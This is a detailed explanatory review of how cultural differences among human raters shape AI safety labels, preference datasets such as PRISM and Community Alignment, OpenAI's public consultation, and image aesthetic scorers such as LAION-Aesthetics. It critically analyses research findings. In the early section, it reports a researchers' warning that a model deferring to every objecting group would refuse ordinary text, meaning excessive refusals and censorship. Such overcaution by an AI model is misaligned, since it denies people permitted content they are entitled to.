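2. It updates this assumption with the votes. After five votes out of five, the probability that a majority of the traditional quadrant would object is 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 0.984. After none out of eight, the probability for the secular quadrant is 0.5<sup>9</sup>, or 0.002.
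3. It multiplies the probability that one quadrant objects by the probability that the other does not. This gives 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

An item counts as culturally sensitive if this score is above 0.5. About 10% of items qualified in most datasets, and about 3% scored above 0.7. The comment about the Church is an extreme case, since only about 3 of the 4,453 usable comments in D3CODE scored above 0.95.

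The 10% figure includes some items on which the quadrants do not really disagree, because small groups of raters can differ by chance. Suppose half the people in each of two quadrants would object to an item, and three raters from each quadrant judge it. The item would count as culturally sensitive about 22% of the time with the 0.5 threshold and 3% of the time with the 0.7 threshold. If only a tenth of people would object, it would exceed the 0.5 threshold about 4% of the time.

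DICES-990 gives better evidence of a real difference. It contains 990 chatbot conversations, with an average of 52 ratings each from people in the United States and India. Only the Indian raters considered 107 of the conversations unsafe, and only the Americans considered another 23 unsafe. Chance alone should have produced similar numbers for the two groups. Much of the gap may exist because the Indian raters were stricter overall, since a majority of them probably considered 223 conversations unsafe, compared with 127 for a majority of the Americans.

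A developer who used only American raters would miss the 107 conversations, or 11% of the dataset, while one who used only Indian raters would miss 23, or 2%. The 10% figure combines the objections of every quadrant, so a developer who left out one quadrant would usually miss less than that.

Saakyan and colleagues describe a missed objection as unsafe content wrongly labelled safe, which assumes that the objecting group is right. Many people would defend the comment about the Church as ordinary criticism. Another example, from CREHate, is a post congratulating Uganda for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters in the secular, self-expression quadrant considered it harmful, compared with one of five in the secular, survival quadrant. A model that always deferred to whoever objected would refuse to produce either text. Saakyan and colleagues warn that such deference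 could lead to excessive refusals and censorship, and suggest adapting models to the places where developers deploy them.

### Models in place of raters

Recruiting raters in every quadrant is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the raters' judgments. They trained two small models on ratings from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE. They also gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano descriptions of the quadrants' values and asked how a rater from each quadrant would respond.

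The researchers scored the models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding unsafe items and penalises flagging safe ones. When half the items are unsafe, labelling every item unsafe scores 0.67. The models did better than this rule on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three with ratings from all four quadrants. They performed worst on the two quadrants that supply the fewest raters.

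This is good evidence against using these particular models as substitutes. It is weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano were small and ran at a low reasoning setting. The target was also uncertain, since a quadrant's verdict on an item might depend on three people.

Models did somewhat better at identifying which items would divide human raters. Saakyan and colleagues trained the two small models to distinguish 485 culturally sensitive comments from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma-3-4B scored 0.72 and DeBERTa-Large 0.71, only slightly above the 0.67 for calling every comment sensitive. DeBERTa's improvement over that baseline was not statistically significant. Training on D3CODE did not help the models find sensitive items in the other datasets. A developer would therefore need to collect ratings from several cultures before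 training such a filter, and even then the filter might save only a little work.

Using several models would not necessarily restore the missing disagreement. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave people and 25 models dilemmas with two possible actions. When people split about evenly, a single model asked repeatedly still favoured the same action more than 90% of the time on average. Among ten models from different developers, each answering once, more than eight agreed on average, even on the most contested dilemmas. These models were giving advice, but a panel of model raters could likewise make a disputed question look nearly settled.

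### Ratings that change from one day to the next

All of this assumes that a rating expresses a view the rater holds. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often doesn't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again. Others form a view on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check for both problems before deciding how to combine raters' judgments.

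The same person sometimes gives very different scores to identical or equivalent text. In PRISM, one rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same polite greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, another rater gave 100 to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Most ratings were steadier. When the same person rated two equivalent versions of a request in PluriHarms, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

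For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average than the other half's. If the inconsistent ratings were only random noise, the two halves should have had about the same average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters equally makes the combined labels too permissive.

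The gap may also arise because a consistency test favours people who are strict without much thought, since someone who gives nearly every prompt a score of 100 will hardly ever contradict themselves. Removing raters also leaves fewer votes, which can reverse a close majority by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

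Their objection weakens the evidence about single items more than the evidence about groups. If raters answered entirely at random, any two large groups would have about the same average. Random inconsistency therefore tends to hide cultural differences, and it doesn't explain why Indian and American raters differed in a consistent direction. But when three people represent a quadrant, one person's change of mind can decide whether an item counts as culturally sensitive.

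Asking raters the same few questions twice would expose those who answer inconsistently, but not a group that always reads "helpful" as "comforting". Interviewing raters about how they understood the instructions might reveal that interpretation.

### Similar averages in advice dilemmas

Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared their human participants and found hardly any difference between demographic groups. They had 550 people choose between two actions in 2,262 situations, with ten people judging each situation. The situations resemble the daughter's dilemma more than they resemble safety-rating tasks. In one, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to an anxious team. For each group, they calculated how often people chose the action that showed a particular trait.

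| Trait | United States | England | Other nationalities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% |

Men and women differed by at most two percentage points on any trait. The largest gap between age groups was six points, on empathy. This is evidence that a rater's age or gender need not matter much when people advise on everyday problems. The ratings provide little evidence about distant cultures, because about 93% of them came from Americans and English people.

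Averages over hundreds of situations can also hide opposite preferences. Suppose one group recommends the empathetic action in every family dispute and never at work, while another does the reverse. If half the situations concern family and half concern work, both groups recommend the empathetic action 50% of the time but disagree about every situation. Ten raters per situation are too few to tell whether anything like this happened.

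## Preference datasets gathered across countries

Ratings that come almost entirely from Americans and English people can't show what people elsewhere want from a chatbot, so several teams have collected preferences in many countries and published who gave each rating. The best known dataset is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

In late 2023 Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participation. The British and American samples matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere the researchers recruited separately in each of 33 countries so that the places with the most online workers would not dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the 1,396 people in a later reanalysis, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), lived in only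 35. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Each participant filled in a survey and then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Unlike a simple choice, the slider records strength of preference. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

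### Model rankings in different groups

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each one beat the others, then repeated the ranking with subsets of the participants. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the ranking included only participants in the United States. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. The choice of participants could therefore change which model a developer selects.

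Some of this movement in the rankings is not cultural. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the top ten models came out nearly level, so a small regional sample can reorder them by chance. Rankings also depended on the topic of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Participants chose their own topics, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, so regional differences could partly reflect what people talked about. The researchers reduced this problem by using only participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also found cases in which several people had asked the same question, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists, and people's ratings still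 differed.

Another experiment tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. If 100 American men picked the model they rated highest on average, their choice tended to serve other Americans less well than a choice by 100 people from the representative sample. A choice by 100 white Americans served the population as a whole at least as well as the representative group's choice, but served non-white Americans worse.

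The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% if people had picked at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect a single model to satisfy a whole population. They are probably right, but the 45% figure alone doesn't prove it. Even people with identical tastes would pick different models on different occasions, because the best model overall doesn't write the best answer to every question.

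### What participants asked for in their own words

Before the conversations, participants wrote a few sentences instructing an imaginary AI model how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of answers, followed by warmth or friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

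Participants who asked for truth meant different things by it. Most just wrote words such as "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted the model to present every side of a question and let them draw the conclusion, while others wanted the expert consensus, with sources. Another group wanted facts that people might not like to hear, and rejected "political correctness". These requests can conflict. If a user asks about a disputed medical treatment, reporting the expert consensus satisfies those who wanted it but may look like censorship to those who rejected "political correctness". One participant who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

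People openly disagreed about other requests. Of the 15% who mentioned how human a model should seem, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many people also attached conditions that a choice between two responses does not record, such as that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

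These percentages may not capture everything people value. Answers averaged about 40 words, and someone who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Sorting the answers also required judgment. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Regional differences were modest. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for caution, which included admitting uncertainty. Men, by comparison, were about 13 points less likely than women to ask for warmth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested many combinations of values and groups without predicting any differences in advance, so a few of these gaps could easily be due to chance. They also point out that PRISM covers the Global South thinly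 and has participants from only one African country, so Mistral's rise in "Africa" may only reflect that country.

People may also choose responses that lack the qualities they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 in which a model had made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two the participant had chosen the response with the most errors. A reward model fitted to those choices would learn to score the less accurate answer higher, even though truthfulness was the quality participants requested most often.

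### Everyday questions in five countries

PRISM participants mostly asked different questions, which makes it hard to separate differences in taste from differences in topic. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) gave participants the same questions. The team, mostly at Meta, worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's population by age, gender, education and region.

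The researchers wrote 60 everyday chatbot prompts, such as requests for travel tips or story ideas. For each prompt, they prepared three responses that differed on one dimension of values. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, one response leaned towards traditional values, another towards secular values, and the third was balanced. Professional translators put everything into the local languages. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose among the three prepared responses and an ordinary one from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

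Choosing the secular response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5 and the traditional one 0, and a person's position on the axis was the average of their scores. The other axis was scored the same way, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0. In every country, most people scored near the middle, but substantial numbers fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The two axes explained little of the difference between countries. An American and an Indian who both want a faith-based answer may therefore have more in common with each other in this respect than with their secular neighbours.

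This seems to contradict the World Values Survey, where the same axes account for most of the variation between countries. But the survey covers many more countries, and its questions deal directly with subjects such as religion and divorce, which bring out these differences more than a request for help with a holiday plan does. Zhang and colleagues also didn't survey any country in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia, so the differences between more distant societies could be larger.

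Some of the spread within countries is also due to chance. If the two axes had equal numbers of prompts, each person answered about seven on each. Someone who picked among the three prepared responses at random would typically land about 0.15 from the middle. The survey clearly shows that people in the same country choose different answers, but less clearly how many of them would lean the same way on another seven prompts.

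### Where the models stood

Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the same prompts. GPT-4o then compared each model's answer with the balanced response that people had seen and judged whether it leaned one way or the other. In English, the answers from all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression quadrant. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many different models produce much the same result. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

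They summarise the gap by reporting that the models' English answers match 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest score that any model received on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.55 for secular values and 0.50 for self-expression (made-up figures), a person who scored 0.70 and 0.60 would count as matched, but one who scored 0.70 and 0.45 would not.

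The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many people liked the models' answers. Someone just below one of the lowest scores counts as unmatched, while someone far above every model counts as matched. The main analysis also leaves out every time a participant chose the ordinary Llama response, which is direct evidence that some people were content with what a model already writes.

Using GPT-4o as the judge adds more uncertainty. It classified the prepared responses correctly 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the axis. If its errors mostly go in one direction, they shift the models' measured positions. But neither its errors nor chance easily explains why 21 models from different developers fall on the same side of both axes while people are spread around the middle.

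The two axes also leave out a great deal. Two secular people may disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be, or whether it should defer to a parent's wishes. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but argue that a preference dataset should capture at least the broad divisions these axes describe. A preliminary study gave them some reason to choose these axes. About 200 people in each country judged sample answers and wrote their own, and the two axes distinguished their preferences particularly well.

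### Answers that no rater is offered

The narrow range of the models' answers affects training because models also write the candidate responses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one, perhaps a reminder that healing takes time.

Suppose a developer collects preferences on a prompt for which all four candidate responses are secular. A religious rater who would have preferred a religious response can only choose among these four. If she picks the warmest, a secular rater may well pick the same one, and the dataset will record agreement even though the two wanted different responses. Hiring more religious raters would not help, because they would choose from the same four. The reward model would learn which secular responses people prefer, but the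 data would contain no evidence of how a religious response compares with them.

Developers usually produce candidate responses by sampling a model several times independently. On the survey prompts, a set of four such responses contained at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, since 1 − 0.96<sup>4</sup> is about 0.15. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help, and it can change the phrasing of a condolence without changing the outlook behind it.

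As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt a single model to write all four responses at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so after a secular condolence it is more likely to write a religious one. The instruction doesn't mention tradition, religion or either axis.

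With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. Independent sampling would reach 60% only if each response had about a 20% chance of being traditional. The models were evidently able to write such responses but seldom did so unprompted.

### Training on more varied candidates

To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. One used independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated samples from Llama alone. In place of human raters, GPT-4o picked whichever response better expressed a chosen value, such as traditional values. Zhang and colleagues then trained two Llama models on each dataset, using four methods ranging from examples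 in the prompt to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned models' answers with the original models' answers. After fine-tuning on either set of independent samples, the models expressed the chosen value more strongly only about half the time, no better than chance. After fine-tuning on negatively correlated samples, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Asking one model for varied answers was therefore much more useful than sampling 21 models separately.

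Training also improved for secular and self-expression values, even though the ordinary responses already expressed them. This makes sense because a model learns from the differences between the responses in a preference dataset. When both responses are secular, the rater's choice gives little information about whether the rater cares that they are secular.

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model could have succeeded by learning GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer. In a check on 120 PRISM comparisons, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time on the traditional–secular axis and 78% on the other. Zhang and colleagues reply that they used the same judge for all three datasets, so the comparison between them is fair. That is a good defence of the claim that candidates matter, but it doesn't show that religious users would recognise their own values in the new answers.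 A model asked for diverse values might write a caricature of piety, and a religious rater might still prefer a tactful secular answer.

Zhang and colleagues have since used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of judgments by real raters from the same five countries. For each opening prompt, raters saw three varied responses and one ordinary Llama response. The table compares the dataset with PRISM.

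| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row is the most useful for studying disagreement. When ten people judge the same four replies, a researcher can see whether they disagree and whether their disagreement correlates with nationality, age or something else. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which helps researchers distinguish a rater who rejected a reply for being religious from one who found it too long.

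### A few native raters

A small number of well-informed raters may be enough for questions about local manners, proverbs or food, which, unlike most of the everyday prompts in Community Alignment, require detailed knowledge of a culture. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and 31,700 responses. Nine native speakers (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) did the main rating, scoring each response from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted the expectations of people from their culture.

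Native speakers also wrote new questions about customs that locals take for granted, using people's posts about culture shock abroad. This helped avoid mistakes the researchers had found in existing data, such as the claim that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish.

The researchers then trained four small models to prefer the highest-rated response to each question over the lowest-rated one. The table shows average scores out of 10 on new questions, before and after training.

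| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues report that this training worked better than training on general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many examples. They also conclude that models that start out weak hardly improve. That is true of Mistral, but Llama started almost as low and gained more than any other model in all three cultures.

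To check the ratings, nine more native speakers scored a sample of the same responses. Agreement was between 0.84 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, far higher than in most studies of preferences. The kind of question probably explains much of this agreement. Two people from Osaka can agree about what a guest should bring to a wedding and still disagree about whether to marry. A few raters can be enough for questions about customs, although two or three are very few to represent Arab culture, which spans many countries. CARE is good evidence that small sets of native judgments can teach a model about local customs, but little evidence that nine people can establish what their societies value.

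### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI sought views from several countries to review its existing Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it reported asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries about difficult cases. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan, with fewer than 40 people per country on average outside the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

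Participants ranked four responses to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had generated the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, which addresses the same problem as negatively correlated sampling. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

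The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec is open to interpretation and that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules.

OpenAI's researchers turned the largest disagreements into proposed edits, some written by a person and some by a model, and internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one accepted edit. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text keeps that restriction, allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", and makes clear that this applies to any politician, party or campaign.

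OpenAI did not adopt two changes that would have made the model more permissive, though many participants supported them. It rejected tailoring political content to particular audiences for now because of the risk of mass manipulation. It agreed with the aim of allowing erotica for consenting adults but postponed the change until it had better safeguards. These decisions may be sensible, since participants judged single replies and had no reason to consider how millions of replies might affect an election. The decisions also show that the public's role was advisory. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final edits reflected what they had meant, and it focused on preferences they shared, leaving their disagreements for later research.

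In a January 2026 follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published criteria that the same participants had written or rated for 986 of the prompts. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man married to several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset includes both requests. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and here it drops the request for Islamic context but keeps one to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

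A test of the criteria on new responses involved 982 people and 140 prompts. Individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. The short and full versions of the criteria did almost equally well, but that result can't show whether the short version lost anything important to a minority, because a minority's requests have little effect on an average score.

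## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and learned scores of beauty

Developers of image generators also rely on people's ratings, sometimes to choose which pictures a model will learn from. The best-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, released in 2022, which estimates how much people would like an image. LAION is a German non-profit that compiles free datasets from the web. One of them, LAION-5B, pairs 5.86 billion images with captions. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, found that about 140 million of these pairs came from the online-shop platform Shopify and 72 million from a site for sharing slides. A developer who wants a generator to make attractive pictures has good reason to filter such a collection, which is too large to filter by hand.

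### From a picture to a score

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that the predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" First CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text, turns the image into a list of 768 numbers, e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>768</sub>, that describe its content and style. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

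$$\text{score} = b + w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_{768} e_{768}$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the scores come close to people's ratings. The predictor doesn't receive a prompt or caption, so it can't take into account what a picture is for. Each weight is the same for every image. If one of CLIP's numbers measured blur, the same amount of blur would change the score equally in a passport photograph and in a picture of dancers.

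LAION's developers also tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. They kept the simple one because they preferred how it ranked LAION's images.

They then scored the 2.37 billion images with English captions and published subsets with different cut-offs. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The team behind Stable Diffusion, an influential image generator, trained its first version on the images that scored 5 or more. This cut-off excluded three quarters of the English-captioned images, and raising it to 6 would have excluded 98% of those that passed.

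### Photographers and AI enthusiasts

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA: photographs from an online contest site, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | Members of the site | 210 |
| SAC: pictures made by early image generators | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
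| LAION-Logos: logos and other images with text | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

Of the contest site's 50 most active reviewers, 41 gave a location, and Buschek and Thorp found that 95% of those were in the United States, Canada or Europe. According to SAC's documentation, its participants are largely WEIRD and their taste probably leans towards the "nerdy" and "esoteric". SAC's 50 most active participants supplied 87% of its ratings. Training used one average score per image, so a picture rated by one person counted as much as a photograph with 210 votes. About 50 people therefore probably determined the scores of nearly 30% of the training images.

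Averaging also removed information about disagreement. The AVA paper reported that the photographs that most divided voters tended to be unconventional. It also warned that voters judged each photograph against its contest's theme, and that photographs in contests on themes such as fear received lower scores. A predictor trained on those scores may have learned to rate frightening pictures lower, even when the photographer meant to frighten people.

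### A museum collection, scored

To find out what the predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images of artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western painting. The table shows ten of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
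| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
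| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

The predictor gave no African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian or Islamic work a score of 6.5 or more. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western tastes in art, which they call an "imperial gaze".

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5, about one in 1,400. At that rate, a department with 6,191 images would have about four. The medians are more informative about the cut-off of 5 used for Stable Diffusion. Only four of the 19 departments had a median above 5, so at least half the images in each of the other 15 would have failed that cut-off.

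A rival explanation is that the predictor gives high scores to flat, realistic pictures and low scores to photographs of objects, whatever culture they come from. The museum's figures support this explanation for most of the gap between departments. European sculpture and decorative art had almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Greek and Roman art, the basis of much of the Western tradition, came last. Islamic works reached a score of 6 more than three times as often as European sculpture and decorative art. Of the 177 highest-scoring images, 176 were paintings, prints, drawings or photographs, and the other was a piece of stained glass. Taylor and colleagues accept that a preference for two-dimensional, figurative art may partly explain their results.

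This doesn't rule out a cultural preference among paintings, because the audit didn't compare similar pictures from different traditions, such as Persian and European portraits. Sixty of the top 177 were Japanese woodblock prints. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a long Western fascination with Japanese art, but by that reasoning, even high scores for non-Western art count as evidence of Western taste. Realism doesn't explain the prints' high scores well either, since Hokusai and Hiroshige, who made most of the highest-scoring ones, used flat areas of colour and strong outlines. Their prints are landscapes, like many of the highest-scoring oil paintings.

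Whichever explanation is right, a filter that rejects photographs of carved masks leaves a generator with fewer masks to learn from, but the remedy depends on the explanation. Hiring raters from more countries would help if the current raters disliked unfamiliar traditions, but might do little if people everywhere gave low marks to photographs of a pot on a grey background.

In WikiArt, which consists mainly of paintings, the predictor scored works with recognisable subjects much higher than abstract ones. The median score was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits and 5.87 for landscapes, compared with 4.94 for abstract paintings. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Parisian streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with only one of Pablo Picasso's 762.

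Not all the evidence fits Taylor and colleagues' suggestion to call the predictor a measure of photorealism. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu, found that the predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. On Baidu's test set, the predictor's scores correlated at only about 0.3 with the ratings of trained professionals, compared with about 0.75 for the company's own scorer. Baidu chose both the test and the raters, so the difference partly shows that its scorer had learned the standard those professionals used.

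### Impressionism in 1874 and now

Impressionism had a median score of 5.89 on WikiArt, among the highest of any style. It was received much less warmly in 1874, when 31 artists, many of them rejected by the official Paris Salon, held their own exhibition. Yi, in *1874*, reports that it drew 3,500 visitors, mostly friends, critics and collectors, while that year's Salon drew half a million. The critic Louis Leroy complained that the legs of Renoir's dancer were "as cottony as the gauze of her skirts". Cox (2024), in *Were the Impressionists really so shocking?*, adds that only four of the 102 works for sale found a buyer.

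The Salon gave its Medal of Honor to a meticulous historical scene by Jean-Léon Gérôme. Cox writes that making that painting exciting to modern viewers takes work, while Impressionist pictures are among the best loved in Western art.

The story of universal rejection is exaggerated, however. World History Encyclopedia's *The Paris Impressionist Exhibitions, 1874-86* describes many reviews as neutral and some as positive. Jules-Antoine Castagnary, for example, praised the show in the newspaper *Le Siècle*. Cox also links the poor sales to France's economic troubles after its defeat by Prussia. Tastes already differed in 1874, and the jury that could make an artist's career held the more conservative view. A scorer trained on that jury's decisions would probably have given Monet's paintings low scores, and a collection filtered with it would have contained few pictures like them.

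The predictor scores Impressionism about the same as the older styles of Realism and Romanticism, which each had a median of 5.87. It gives much lower scores to abstract art, which museums now prize. Its scores seem to reflect a broad popular liking for recognisable scenes more than the judgment of present-day critics. They also reflect dated tastes, since the contest ratings end in 2012 and LAION had released no new predictor by January 2026. If people come to like pictures partly by seeing them often, as may happen with musical consonance, filtering out unfamiliar styles could also slow the next change in taste.

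### Scorers that read the prompt

Newer scorers are reward models in the usual sense, so they take the prompt as well as the image as input. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how three of the best known were trained. PickScore learned from anonymous website visitors who typed prompts and clicked on the image they preferred. For ImageReward, raters scored each image for how well it matched the prompt, how faithful it looked and whether it was harmless, then ranked the images. HPS (Human Preference Score) learned from rankings in which image quality took precedence over matching the prompt.

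Both the raters and the ratings used to train the third version of HPS were selected for agreement. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of images and agreed about 80% of the time. New raters had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Nine to 19 raters then judged each pair in the main dataset, and only pairs with an agreement level above 95% went into training. If that figure is the share of raters who agreed, one dissenter among 19 was enough to exclude a pair. Like OpenAI's selection of raters for InstructGPT, this made the data more consistent but removed disagreement, in this case about taste.

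### Attractive faces

People's choices between images can also reflect how attractive they find the person shown, rather than the quality of the image. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Even between the two real photographs, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This happened when they were asked about "image fidelity/quality" and, more strongly, when they were asked about "aesthetic preference".

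The effect could change the rankings on a leaderboard. Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate a contest between attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished 124 points ahead on Elo, a rating system from chess, which means they would win about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points. The two contests aren't equivalent, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first and 10 in the second.

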